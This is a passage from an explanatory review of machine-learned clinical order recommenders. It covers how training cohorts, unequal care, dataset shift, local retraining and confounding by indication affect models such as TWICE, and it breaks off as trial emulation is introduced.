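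They then matched patients so that the cohorts would be comparable. Low-mortality clinicians had seen the patients in one cohort, and another cohort drew on the patients of all clinicians. They trained a recommender to produce order lists from each cohort. For six common admission diagnoses, they tested how well each list separated the orders that clinical guidelines recommend from other orders. They also tested the lists against the orders of patients who had done better than expected.

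| Source of the order list | AUROC against guidelines | Mean AUROC against patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital committees' order sets | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.78 |

The lists learned from all clinicians agreed best with both standards. Jonathan Chen, the study's senior author, told the blog that pooling had essentially canceled out the unusual habits of individual doctors. The committees' result is surprising, since committees can read the guidelines. An order set may score lower on AUROC if it doesn't rank its items, and committees also include routine items that no guideline mentions.

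The researchers interpreted the difference between the two groups of clinicians as a bias-variance tradeoff. Bias is the error that would remain if the model learned from unlimited patients, for instance because the clinicians it copies share a bad habit. Variance is the error that comes from having too few patients. Training only on the best clinicians' patients may reduce bias, but it raises variance because the model has fewer patients to learn from.

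The cohort from all clinicians had 5,230 patients, and the low-mortality cohort had 1,046. If 500 patients in the first cohort and 100 in the second had the same diagnosis, and 5% of them should get a certain order, the standard error of the observed frequency would be 1.0 percentage point in the first and 2.2 points in the second. Rare but sensible orders would therefore move up and down the smaller cohort's list by chance. The comparison mixes the effect of which doctors were included with the effect of cohort size. A list learned from 1,046 patients of all clinicians would help to separate the two.

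The labels were also rough. Chen defended using death rates by saying "you can't really game mortality", which is true, but an individual clinician's effect on outcomes is hard to measure. *Quantifying Nurse and Physician Clinical Performance for Mechanically Ventilated Patients* covers 17,082 clinical encounters at five academic hospitals. Differences between physicians explained 4% of the variation in how patients' severity of illness changed, and differences between nurses explained 6%. When the researchers randomly split the patients in half and scored each clinician on both halves, the two scores were only moderately correlated. Some of Stanford's low-mortality clinicians were probably lucky, which would make that group's habits more like everyone else's. The group's patients also got orders from colleagues outside it.

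Pooling doctors' decisions removes mistakes only if the doctors make different ones. If 100 doctors each choose the wrong drug for 30% of patients, independently of one another, the chance that half or more of them are wrong about a given patient is below one in 10,000. If they all learned the same mistake in training, adding more doctors doesn't help. Vancomycin for low-risk pneumonia, a common order in the Stanford data, is probably a shared mistake. The study also tested agreement with guidelines for a diagnosis as a whole, so it gives little information about orders that depend on the details of a patient's case.

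*Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) compares order patterns from a university teaching service, where trainees work in teams with a supervisor, with patterns from a service staffed only by fully qualified physicians. The patterns varied somewhat, but the top results were similar, and the lists agreed with practice guidelines. A doctor on either service would probably see much the same first suggestions whichever group the software had learned from. This is reassuring about common orders, but it is weaker evidence about calibration, because two services can rank the same orders highest and still place them at quite different rates.

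Reputation is another way to choose experts. Streiffer and colleagues asked 437 clinicians to name up to ten colleagues who were especially good at diagnosing patients with unclear symptoms. Only 93 replied. The researchers built a network from the nominations and ranked clinicians with measures such as PageRank, which gives more weight to nominations from people whom others also nominate. They identified 25 "peer-recommended" clinicians.

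Because 25 clinicians provide few visits, the researchers trained a general model on all clinicians' visits and then fine-tuned a copy by continuing its training on the 25 clinicians' visits. This is a sensible compromise between bias and variance, because the copy keeps what it learned from everyone about uncommon orders while its predictions shift toward the 25 clinicians' habits.

To compare the two models with real practice, Streiffer and colleagues had ten primary care clinicians review 80 visits each. Each visit came with a list of diagnoses and orders from the general model, the fine-tuned model or the clinician who had seen the patient, and the reviewers didn't know which. They marked the items they disagreed with and noted what was missing. The researchers had decided beforehand to call two sources equivalent if they differed by less than one objection per visit. The models' diagnoses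 met that standard when compared with the treating clinicians', but their orders did not.

Having reviewers judge the lists is a better test than comparing them with the log, because a reviewer can reject what the original doctor did. But the reviewers judged by their own habits, so a list can also do well by being conventional.

The choice of experts also affects which patients a model learns about. *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* describes a model trained on endocrinologists' past prescriptions to help doctors who aren't diabetes specialists choose among 44 drugs. Specialists tend to see the difficult cases, so a family doctor's patient with mild, recent diabetes may have few counterparts in the endocrinologists' records. The model would then be copying expert decisions made for a different kind of patient.

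### A model for each clinician

Developers could also predict each clinician's orders separately instead of averaging across clinicians. Knecht and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's behavioral policy, which is the probability that the clinician takes each possible action, given everything recorded about the patient so far. Their method trains a general model on all clinicians, then fine-tunes a copy on each clinician's patients to estimate that clinician's policy. In the example above, the two copies would predict 90% and 10%.

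They aim to find the clinician who gets the best results with a given kind of patient and to recommend what that clinician would do. This requires two main assumptions. The first is that patients with the same record are matched to doctors by chance, which is plausible in an emergency department, where the next free doctor often takes the next patient. The second is that a doctor affects the outcome only through actions in the record. This would be false if, for example, some doctors got better results because they had a talent for getting patients to describe their symptoms. If both assumptions hold, patients should do as well with any doctor who follows the best doctor's policy as they would with the best doctor.

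In the published experiment, Knecht and colleagues trained and tested only the general model, not models for individual clinicians. They expect that few clinicians will have enough patients for a model of their own, so it may be necessary to group clinicians into types. They also acknowledge that a patient often has several doctors even within one emergency visit, which makes it unclear whose policy the orders reflect.

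A personal model also has a drawback as a recommender. It would predict group B's orders better than a general model because it would stop suggesting the drug to them. If group A is right, the general model's 50% would at least nudge group B toward the drug, while the personal model would leave their habit alone. Knowing a doctor's habits is more useful when the purpose is to change them. *Machine learning-based prediction of low-value care for hospitalized patients* describes a model that predicts orders for albumin, a blood protein that hospitals often give with little benefit. The researchers plan to add each clinician's past use of albumin so that they can tailor prompts to reconsider for the doctors most likely to order it.

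### Unequal care in the order log

The weighted average also includes patients who may not have been treated equally. Rough and colleagues cite evidence of racial and gender inequities in prescribing for some conditions, particularly pain, and warn that their training data may contain such inequities.

Suppose patients from groups X and Y come to the emergency department with equally painful broken arms, and doctors order a strong painkiller for 60% of group X and 45% of group Y. TWICE's sequences begin with sex, race and ethnicity, so a model of that kind could learn both rates. Its predictions would be calibrated within each group, so an audit that compared them with the order log group by group would find nothing wrong. If the screen shows only orders with a predicted probability above 50%, it will suggest the painkiller for all of these patients in group X and none in group Y, turning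 a 15-point gap in care into a 100-point gap in suggestions.

Developers can leave race out of the record. If the groups are equally large and nothing else in the record tells them apart, the model will predict 52.5% for every patient. But other entries, such as a patient's language or insurance, often carry some of the same information.

Patients can also get unequal care when every doctor treats all of them alike. Go back to the doctors who order a drug for 90% or 10% of their patients, whatever group the patients belong to. If 70% of group X and 40% of group Y see the first kind of doctor, the rates are

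- group X: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%
- group Y: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

A provider-agnostic model learns the same kind of gap in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the painkiller example, the hospital has to change how doctors treat group Y, whereas here it has to change which doctors group Y can see or make the two kinds of doctor practice more alike. Researchers can tell the cases apart only if the data identify the clinicians, so removing physicians' names to protect privacy also hides the cause of the gap.

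Differences in testing can also affect a model because a test that nobody ordered leaves no result in the record. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Potential source of bias in AI models* using lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 patients with sepsis, 30 of whom have high lactate. If doctors measure lactate in 90 patients in group X and 70 in group Y, the records will show about 27 high results for group X and 21 for group Y. A model that suggests treatment when it finds a high result would then miss about three patients in group X and nine in group Y, even if its input did not include race.

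It is hard to separate unequal care from different needs when measuring such gaps. Abu Hussein and colleagues compared lactate testing by sex, language proficiency, and race and ethnicity only among intensive care patients who met the same definition of sepsis. But that definition relies partly on laboratory results, so patients whom doctors rarely test are less likely to be counted as having sepsis.

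Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched each Black adult in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals with a White adult of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage score, the urgency rating patients get on arrival. None of those four factors can explain a difference in testing within the pairs. But staff assign the triage score, and if they underrate the urgency of Black patients' illnesses, matching on the score hides that part of the inequality.

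Streiffer and colleagues checked their model's accuracy by age, sex, race and type of insurance, and made the same comparisons in the blinded review. The review is more informative because a reviewer can object that an order is missing even if the original doctor never placed it. A hospital could add a simple check by changing only the race token in a patient's record and comparing the two lists of suggestions. That would expose the gap in painkillers but not the one caused by missing lactate results, because those results would be absent from both versions of the record.

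## What happens at another hospital or in a later year?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A hospital that buys a model built elsewhere faces this shift from the first day, while one that builds its own faces it gradually as staff, drugs and habits change. TWICE's mean AUROC fell from 0.83 to about 0.75 when tested on two databases from outside its health system. A Stanford recommender built on four-year-old records scored less than a fifth as high on uncommon orders as one built on the previous year's records.

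### Five kinds of shift

The chance that a hospital sees a patient with record x and that a clinician then places order y is the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor describes the hospital's mix of patients, and the second describes what its clinicians do for a patient with a given record. If only the mix changes, a model that has learned the second factor well stays correct. Suppose doctors give vancomycin to 80% of pneumonia patients who have had a resistant infection before and to 30% of the others. At a hospital where 20% of pneumonia patients have had one, 40% of all pneumonia patients get the drug. At a hospital with the same habits where half have had one, 55% do. A model that predicts 80% for patients with a past resistant infection and 30% for the others is correct at both hospitals.

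A model's average accuracy can change with the mix of patients, even if the model does as well as before on each kind of patient. Rough and colleagues' drug model did much better in obstetrics than in general medicine, so its average would be lower at a hospital without a maternity ward.

Different local practice changes the second factor. Suppose the doctors at another hospital prefer doxycycline to azithromycin for pneumonia. The man with pneumonia would have the same record there, so the model would still put azithromycin near the top of his list, and his doctor would have to search for doxycycline. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, a study of a US-trained model at an Italian hospital, describes such models as reflecting the diseases, guidelines and treatment pathways of the place they come from.

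Codes and drug lists can change while care stays the same. Chen and colleagues noted that at Stanford, a panel that detects respiratory viruses by their genetic material replaced an older one that used fluorescent antibodies. Doctors order either panel for the same reason, but a recommender treats them as unrelated items. A recommender trained on records from before the switch will keep suggesting the old panel, which the laboratory no longer offers, and can't suggest the new one.

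Hospitals also timestamp data differently. Some record a blood result at the time the laboratory reported it, and others at the time the nurse drew the blood. With the second method, the man's high white cell count would appear at 21:06 instead of 21:40, and a model tested on stored records could suggest antibiotics half an hour before anybody knew the result. It would do worse in live use, where the result isn't available until the laboratory reports it. Routines can also mislead a model. If a hospital draws its routine blood samples at midnight, a model trained at a hospital that draws them at six in the morning may treat every midnight sample as a sign that somebody is worried about the patient.

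New treatments, diseases and guidelines make a model out of date even if it stays at the hospital where it was trained. Developers must retrain the model before it can suggest a new drug, because the drug has no token. The use of existing drugs can also change. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the antiviral oseltamivir ranked sixth among the orders most associated with pneumonia admissions at Stanford, but in 2012 it wasn't in the top eleven. A recommender can also change ordering patterns itself if its suggestions influence what clinicians order.

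### Connecting a model to a new hospital

Before a model can run at a new hospital, someone has to translate that hospital's records into the tokens the model learned. Lyu and colleagues did this for two public intensive care databases, MIMIC-IV from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and eICU from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They matched bedside measurements item by item and converted the units. They matched laboratory results by unit and LOINC code, an international code for laboratory tests, and drug orders by name and route.

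A difference in units can be enough to make a model fail at another hospital. A normal creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is about 1.0 mg/dL in American hospitals and about 88 µmol/L in most European ones. Without the conversion, a model trained on American records would place nearly every European patient in the top decile and predict orders as if they had kidney failure.

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
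|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results with a match | 86.8% | 98.4% |
| Drug orders with a match | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Procedure and imaging orders | Not mapped | Not mapped |
| Diagnoses | Not mapped | Not mapped |

More than a tenth of the drug orders in each database had no match. If the man's ceftriaxone has no match and drops out of the sequence, his pneumonia appears untreated, and the model will probably suggest an antibiotic he is already getting. Replacing the drug with a token for "other" preserves the fact that someone ordered a drug, but not that it was an antibiotic.

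A match can also be misleading. Two of TWICE's tasks are to predict whether a patient's blood will become too acidic. TWICE and the conventional model both had AUROCs of about 0.78 on these tasks in the original database, but between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two outside databases. In eICU, the scores dropped even though 98.4% of laboratory results had a match. Lyu and colleagues had planned in advance to repeat the analysis without these tasks, because the laboratory codes that define the outcome differ between the databases.

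TWICE's sequences begin with the year of admission, and its training data cover only 2017 to 2025. The researchers therefore labeled the eICU stays from 2014 and 2015 as 2017. A hospital that used the model in 2027 would have the same problem, because that year is also outside the training data.

An order recommender also has to translate its output into the hospital's own orders. A model that predicts death only has to read the local record, but to suggest ceftriaxone, the software has to match the code J01DD04 to an entry in the local catalog, which may list several doses and routes. TWICE's tokens don't include the dose, so the hospital would have to supply one.

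### TWICE away from home

Lyu and colleagues drew 5,000 intensive care stays from each database and ran TWICE and the conventional model on them without retraining or recalibration. They used only the 133 eICU hospitals that had recorded heart rates and named drug orders for at least half of their stays, so the results cover only hospitals whose records were complete enough to test the models. The scores below are averages over the 17 tasks that they could score everywhere.

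| | Home test patients | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, TWICE | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| AUROC, conventional model | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Calibration error, TWICE | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Calibration error, conventional model | 0.013 | 0.057 | 0.080 |

In MIMIC-IV, TWICE ranked a patient who would have the event below one who wouldn't 26% of the time, compared with 17% in its original database. The conventional model's ranking worsened about as much in MIMIC-IV and more in eICU. Lyu and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from differences between the databases, which affect both models.

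Thinner records are probably one of those differences. The conventional model's summary of the past 24 hours averaged 154 recorded values per prediction at the hospital where it was trained, 84 in MIMIC-IV and 55 in eICU. The experiment can't separate the effect of thinner records from the effects of differences in patients and care. Training a model on each outside database with the same inputs would have shown how well any model could predict there.

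Calibration worsened in both models on outside data. The conventional model was much better calibrated at the hospital where the models were trained, but that advantage disappeared in MIMIC-IV and roughly halved in eICU. A hospital would have to recalibrate either model on its own patients before showing anyone the model's probabilities.

We can learn little about orders from these results. Only one of TWICE's original 19 tasks involved an order, for imaging. Nobody had mapped imaging orders, so that task had no positive cases in either database and was dropped. The remaining 17 tasks concern events such as low oxygen, low blood pressure, the start of ventilation, discharge and death. Lyu and colleagues tested predictions of the drug orders that follow an abnormal value, such as insulin for high potassium, only on patients from their own health system. They had matched most drug orders in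 both outside databases, so a similar test on those databases looks feasible.

A model's predictions of orders would probably lose more accuracy at another hospital or in a later year than its predictions of outcomes. An order depends directly on what local doctors usually do, whereas a patient's blood pressure depends on the illness as well as the care. The exceptions would be orders that doctors nearly everywhere give in the same emergency, such as a drug to raise dangerously low blood pressure.

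### How fast old orders lose their value

The best evidence on how these models perform across years comes from Stanford, where Chen and colleagues built counting recommenders from different years of records and tested them all on about 26,000 admissions in 2013. Each recommender used the first four hours of a patient's record to rank the orders for the next 24 hours. Weighted recall, shown in the last row, gives more credit for finding uncommon orders.

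| Training records from | 2009 | 2012 | 2009 to 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 10,727 | 12,503 | 34,812 | 11,278 |
| AUROC | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Precision of top ten | 29.8% | 36.8% | 35.4% | 38.0% |
| Weighted recall of top ten | 2.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 16.5% |

The recommender trained on 2009 records had an AUROC only 0.034 lower than the one trained on 2012 records, but its weighted recall was less than a fifth as high. Blood counts stay common from year to year, while more specific orders change. The two recommenders had nearly the same number of training patients, so the age of the data mattered more than the amount. Adding the three older years of records to the 2012 data almost tripled the number of patients but made every score slightly worse.

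The 2013 column is an upper limit that no hospital could reach in practice, because it would have to train on data from a year that hadn't happened yet. Judging by the patient counts, some of the test patients also seem to have been in that recommender's training data.

To see which diagnoses had changed most, the researchers compared the ranked order lists for 2009 and 2012. At each rank k they took Aₖ, the share of the top k orders that the two lists had in common. They then averaged these shares with weights that shrink down the list, a measure called rank-biased overlap:

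RBO = Σₖ (1 − p) pᵏ⁻¹ Aₖ, with p = 0.98

The score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Admissions for chemotherapy scored 0.67, because chemotherapy follows fixed protocols. Pneumonia scored 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. With p = 0.98, the first ten ranks carry only 18% of the weight, so the score depends on far more of the list than a doctor would see. In the top ten, the two chemotherapy lists shared eight orders and the two pneumonia lists shared five. Across diagnoses, the recommender tended to predict the orders of 2013 better when the list was more stable (correlation 0.63).

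If the man with pneumonia had come to the hospital in 2012, a recommender built in 2009 would have suggested a respiratory virus panel, isolation and oseltamivir to his doctor. The first eleven orders on the 2009 list did not include ceftriaxone or azithromycin, the antibiotics she chose.

Some of this change has little to do with medical judgment. Chen and colleagues mention that hospitals have shifted to coding some pneumonia patients as having sepsis. If those are the sickest patients, the orders recorded under "pneumonia" change even if every patient gets the same care. The staff also change. Each year, between 29% and 41% of the clinicians who placed orders at Stanford hadn't placed any the year before, so a test on a later year is partly a test on new clinicians.

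The Stanford group later tried to estimate how fast order data lose their relevance. One month of records from 2012 predicted the orders of 2013 better than all twelve months of 2009, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.88. Older records helped only when the researchers gave them less weight, halving it about every four months:

weight = 0.5^(age in months ÷ 4)

If a record's weight halves every four months, a record from a year ago counts for an eighth as much as a new one, and a record from three years ago for 1/512. All the records a hospital has stored then carry about as much weight as six months of new ones. Even the recommender built on 2009 data predicted orders better than the order sets written by committees, which had an AUROC of 0.81.

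The half-life comes from one hospital and a method that counts pairs of items, and 2009 was an unusual comparison year because of the flu pandemic. Other models may not need data this recent. For example, neural networks that take the year as an input can in principle learn to distinguish what has changed from what hasn't.

### Pretrained models in later years

Most tests of larger models on later years have concerned patient outcomes. Researchers pretrained networks on Stanford admissions from 2009 to 2012, then tested how well they predicted death in hospital, a long stay, readmission and transfer to intensive care in admissions up to 2021. The networks generally ranked patients by risk better than logistic regression on simple counts, in both early and later years. But in 2017 to 2021, their probabilities for death and readmission were worse calibrated than the simpler model's.

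*DT-Transformer* (Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of diagnoses trained on the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, the health system behind TWICE. The model used records through the end of 2022 to predict which diseases patients would be diagnosed with for the first time in 2024, leaving 2023 as a gap. The median AUROC over 898 diseases was 0.713. For predicting the next diagnosis in held-out patients from the training years, the median was 0.871.

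Most of that gap probably comes from predicting further ahead rather than from the later calendar year. The next diagnosis typically came 42 days later, while the 2024 diagnoses were one to two years away. On the held-out patients, the median stayed above 0.75 for predictions up to a year ahead and above 0.70 at three years, so the longer horizon alone would produce a score of roughly 0.713.

The model made its predictions after the fact, from stored records, although Zhu and colleagues call this evaluation prospective. At least 93% of the test patients must also have been in the training data, although their 2024 diagnoses were not. The model outperformed a baseline using only age and sex on 80% of diseases, compared with 96% in the held-out test, and its average for pregnancy and childbirth was worse than the baseline's. This is at best indirect evidence about order prediction, because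 a hospital can change its first-choice antibiotic in a month, while a diabetic patient's risk of kidney disease changes slowly.

### Pooling records from many hospitals

One remedy is to train on so many hospitals that few patients or practices are new to the model. Comet is the largest attempt, trained on the pooled records of 310 health systems in Epic's Cosmos database. Epic gives access to Cosmos and the tools built on it only to health systems that contribute records, so a hospital that used Comet would probably have some of its own patients in the pool. Contributors also use the same record software, which should make it easier to map their records to the model's inputs.

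Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on orders. For 10,000 visits of each of three types, it predicted the visit's drugs, tests and procedures better than a list of the patient's past ones did. Those visits came from the same pool as the training data, however, so the result doesn't show how Comet would do at a health system outside it. An average over 310 systems would also hardly change if the model worked badly at five of them.

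Pooling data from several hospitals also averages their habits, just as it averages clinicians' habits, so a model without information identifying the hospital may fit none of them well.

### Training together without sharing records

Hospitals often can't pool records because of privacy law or the risk of a breach. In federated training, each hospital keeps its own records and shares only the network's parameters. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, using 122,251 intensive care admissions at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. Experts had already translated all three sets of records into one shared format.

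The simplest method, federated averaging, works in rounds. A central server sends the same network to every site. Each site trains its copy on part of its own records and sends the parameters back. The server then averages them, normally giving each site a weight in proportion to its data:

θ = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) θₖ

Here θₖ denotes the parameters from site k, nₖ is its number of training examples and n is the total across sites. If the sites were weighted by number of admissions, Northwestern would have a weight of 54%, Beth Israel 28% and Chicago 18%. The server sends the average back to the sites and the next round begins.

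The researchers tested how well the models predicted 12 events after the first day in intensive care. Most were abnormal results, but three were treatments that clinicians start: ventilation, drugs to raise blood pressure, and continuous dialysis. They first used mean AUROC to measure how much performance dropped when a model was moved to another hospital and how much it improved with pooled data.

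| | Trained at the same site | Trained at another site | Trained on all three sites' pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |

The generative model lost 0.025 when it moved to a new site, and gradient boosting lost 0.079. The generative model's loss looks much smaller than TWICE's 0.067 to 0.093, but the two tests differ. Burkhart and colleagues used the generative model to summarize each patient's first day, then fitted a small logistic regression to turn the summary into a prediction. Their description suggests that they fitted the regression on the receiving site's own patients. If so, the generative model had some local training that the transferred gradient boosting model and TWICE didn't. The careful shared format must also have helped.

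Federated averaging performed nearly as well as pooling the data. After a single pass through the data, the federated model had a mean AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.800 for the pooled model. One round gave 0.767 and five gave 0.779, while fifty rounds were no better than ten. But FedAdam, a more elaborate way of combining the parameters, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below the pooled model.

However, a model trained only on a site's own records, also in a single pass, averaged 0.787, so a site with plenty of data gained nothing from the federated model. Even full pooling added only 0.006 to the best local models. Federation was most useful to sites with few records. When the researchers reduced a site's training data, a model trained at the other two sites usually did better than the local one, until the local model had about 3,000 training examples.

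### Local training and regular retraining

A hospital can also take a model from elsewhere and continue its next-token training on local records. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, moved models from Stanford to Beth Israel and Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. According to Burkhart and colleagues, continued training on local data quickly matched the best local performance. They similarly recommend that a hospital with few records start from a multi-site model and rely more on its own data as they accumulate.

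The University of Chicago contributed 22,000 admissions over seven years, or about 3,100 a year, so a hospital of that size would pass the 3,000-admission mark in about a year. It might take longer for orders. If order data became outdated as quickly as they did at Stanford, the hospital's whole archive would be as useful as about 1,600 recent admissions, and a shared model would remain useful. This estimate combines figures from two very different models, so it is only a rough guide.

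Regular retraining helps a model keep up with new codes, drugs and staff, and the Stanford results suggest that this matters more than training on a larger archive of records. The hospital must repeat its tests after each retraining, because the earlier results may not apply to the new model.

Local training can make a model's suggestions worse in a way that none of these scores would show. Suppose doctors at the hospital where a model was built give vancomycin to 15% of pneumonia patients at low risk of resistant infection, and doctors at the hospital that buys it give the drug to 60%. The imported model will underestimate the second hospital's rate by 45 percentage points, and local training will correct the error. But the man with pneumonia doesn't need vancomycin, so he would have been better off with the imported model. Before switching to the retrained version, the hospital could ask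 its pharmacists and infection specialists to review the suggestions that local training added or removed.

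## Can the model tell which order would help the patient?

To suggest what the patient needs, and not just what local doctors would order, software has to estimate how the patient would do with and without the order. Researchers have not yet shown that any model trained on health records can do this reliably. Lyu and colleagues added an order for potassium chloride, which raises potassium, to the records of patients whose potassium was already dangerously high. TWICE then predicted a higher chance that the next potassium result would be lower, almost as if the order had been for insulin, which lowers potassium.

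### Predicting an order and predicting its effect

Suppose the outcome Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. For patients with record x, the effect of an order is

effect(x) = P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

where Y₁ is the outcome if the doctor places the order and Y₀ is the outcome if she doesn't. Each patient has only one of these outcomes, so no entry in the log contains the difference. An order can be very likely and have no effect, like vancomycin for the man with pneumonia if ordinary bacteria caused his infection.

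Simulating a patient's future with and without an order in the record does not reliably show whether the order would help. Generative event models can make this comparison because they predict outcomes as well as orders, but they learn P(Y = 1 | x, order), the probability of the outcome among patients whose doctors chose that order. The doctors' reasons for choosing it often affect the outcome too.

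### Why a drug that raises blood pressure can seem to lower it

Norepinephrine is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Take 1,000 patients with identical records whose mean arterial pressure has just fallen below 65 mmHg, a common threshold for treatment. For 800 of them the drop is a passing dip, and the other 200 are going into shock. Their doctors can tell the difference from cold, mottled skin, which nobody enters in the structured record. The numbers are invented:

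| | Patients | Got norepinephrine | Pressure recovers within an hour with the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing dip | 800 | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| Shock | 200 | 160 | 40% | 10% |

Norepinephrine helps both groups. If all 1,000 patients got it, 720 would recover within the hour, and if none did, 580 would, a true effect of +14 percentage points. But in the log, 96 of the 200 patients who got the drug recovered (48%), compared with 536 of the 800 who didn't (67%). The drug appears to reduce the chance of recovery by 19 percentage points because doctors gave it mainly to the patients who were going into shock.

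This is confounding by indication, the bias that arises because doctors give treatments to patients who are already ill in a particular way. A model trained on these records would predict recovery in 48% of patients after a norepinephrine order, which would be correct for patients whose doctors had chosen the drug. It would be wrong only if used to decide whether to give the drug. Adding more patients wouldn't remove the bias, because a million records like these would give the same 48% and 67%.

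If the record did show who was in shock, standard methods could recover the true effect. One of them, inverse-probability weighting, weights each patient by 1 ÷ the probability of getting the treatment they got. Doctors gave norepinephrine to 5% of the patients with a passing dip, so each of those 40 treated patients counts as 20. They gave it to 80% of the patients in shock, so each of those 160 counts as 1.25. The weighted number of recoveries with the drug is then 32 × 20 + 64 × 1.25 = 720 out of 1,000, the correct figure. The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 580.

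### Writing the order in

Lyu and colleagues compared simulated futures the way a trial compares groups of patients. Each scenario starts at an event that usually prompts treatment, such as a potassium of at least 6.0 mmol/L. In the control arm, the sampler redraws whenever the model produces any of the drugs under study. In a treatment arm, the researchers insert one order after the typical delay in the training data, which is 63 minutes for high potassium. The model then continues the patient's care without restrictions. The difference between the arms estimates the effect of ordering the drug now and then giving usual care.

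That difference is a causal effect only under two assumptions. The first, no unmeasured confounding, is that the record contains everything that influenced both the order and the outcome. The mottled skin in the norepinephrine example violates this assumption. The second, positivity, is that similar patients received each option. If doctors had given norepinephrine to every patient in shock, the records would not show how such patients do without it, and a model would have to extrapolate from the patients with a passing dip.

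Positivity, the requirement that similar patients could plausibly receive either treatment or no treatment, is hard to meet in intensive care, where the right response to an emergency is often obvious. The researchers found only 2 to 111 patients per treatment for whom both options were plausible, too few for one of their planned analyses.

The researchers tested the assumptions with orders whose effects are already known. They chose the outcomes and the expected direction of each effect in advance. An effect passed if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the expected side of zero.

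### Side effects and an inert drug

Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so confounding by indication should distort side effects less than intended ones. TWICE predicted all four that the researchers had specified:

| Order written in | Known side effect | Change in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, for high potassium | Blood sugar below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours | +3.1 points |
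| Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Heart rate below 50 within 6 hours | +3.3 points |
| Propofol, a sedative | Mean arterial pressure below 65 within 2 hours | +2.2 points |
| Dexamethasone, a steroid | Blood sugar above 180 mg/dL within 24 hours | +10.9 points |

Two of these effects were specific to the drug. The other drugs tested for high potassium raised the chance of low blood sugar by at most 0.6 points, and dexmedetomidine slowed the heart about twice as often as the other two sedatives did. Blood pressure fell by about the same amount after all three sedatives, so the fall may partly reflect the kind of patient who needs sedation. Nurses also check blood sugar more often after giving insulin, so part of the insulin effect could come from finding low values that would otherwise be missed.

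If the model treated every order as a sign of illness, it would predict changes even after an irrelevant drug. The researchers tested this by adding pantoprazole, which protects the stomach, to every scenario. It did not change any predicted primary outcome for high potassium, low blood sugar or low blood pressure. Three of its effects in other scenarios were statistically distinguishable from zero, but none exceeded 0.6 points.

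Pantoprazole is a fairly easy test, because doctors give it to many intensive care patients as a precaution, so the order is little guide to how ill someone is. Calcium is a harder test, because doctors give it for high potassium although it doesn't lower the level. TWICE's predicted effect of calcium on potassium was +0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to +1.6. The interval includes zero, so TWICE passed this test too, though less clearly.

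### Opposite treatments

The hardest test concerned the value a treatment is meant to correct, which Lyu and colleagues call its target. In four scenarios, they compared the treatment guidelines recommend with one that should make the target worse.

| Problem | Recommended treatment | Predicted effect on the target | Opposite treatment | Predicted effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Better, +1.8 points | Potassium chloride | Better, +1.3 points |
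| Low blood sugar | Dextrose, a sugar | Better | Insulin | Better, by about as much |
| Low oxygen on a ventilator | More oxygen | Better | Less oxygen | Better, by about as much |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine | Worse, −1.4 points | Nicardipine, which lowers blood pressure | Not worse |

The opposite treatment did not make the target worse in any of the four. For high potassium, the outcome was whether the next result within four hours would be below 5.5 mmol/L. That cutoff lies inside TWICE's top potassium decile, so the test shows the direction of an effect better than its size. The researchers had named a different outcome as primary, a result below 6.0 mmol/L within two hours. On that outcome, both effects were smaller, and the effect of potassium chloride could have been zero.

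The potassium result has a plausible explanation. When red blood cells burst in the sample tube, they leak potassium and the laboratory reports a falsely high value. A doctor who recognizes this may give potassium chloride to a patient whose true potassium is low, and the next result will be lower than the false one. So a potassium chloride order soon after a high result in the training data probably means the result was wrong. The model has learned a true pattern in the records, but the pattern reflects errors in the samples rather than the effect of the drug.

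The researchers also checked whether missing measurements could explain the results, since an outcome based on a measured value includes only the futures in which someone measures it. Blood sugar was measured within the hour in 48% of futures with dextrose, 41% with insulin and 35% in the control arm, so part of the blood sugar result may come from differences in which futures were counted. Oxygen was measured in 98% of futures in every arm, so missing measurements can't explain why less oxygen seemed to help.

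These errors would matter in a recommender. If software ranked treatments for high potassium by their simulated chance of lowering it, potassium chloride would come second, above calcium, even though potassium chloride can stop the heart of a patient whose potassium really is high. For low blood pressure, the software would rank norepinephrine below doing nothing.

### Two trials, simulated

The researchers then tried to reproduce two published trials using a method called trial emulation. They selected patients who met each trial's entry criteria, inserted the trial drug into their records and compared the predicted deaths in hospital with the published result.

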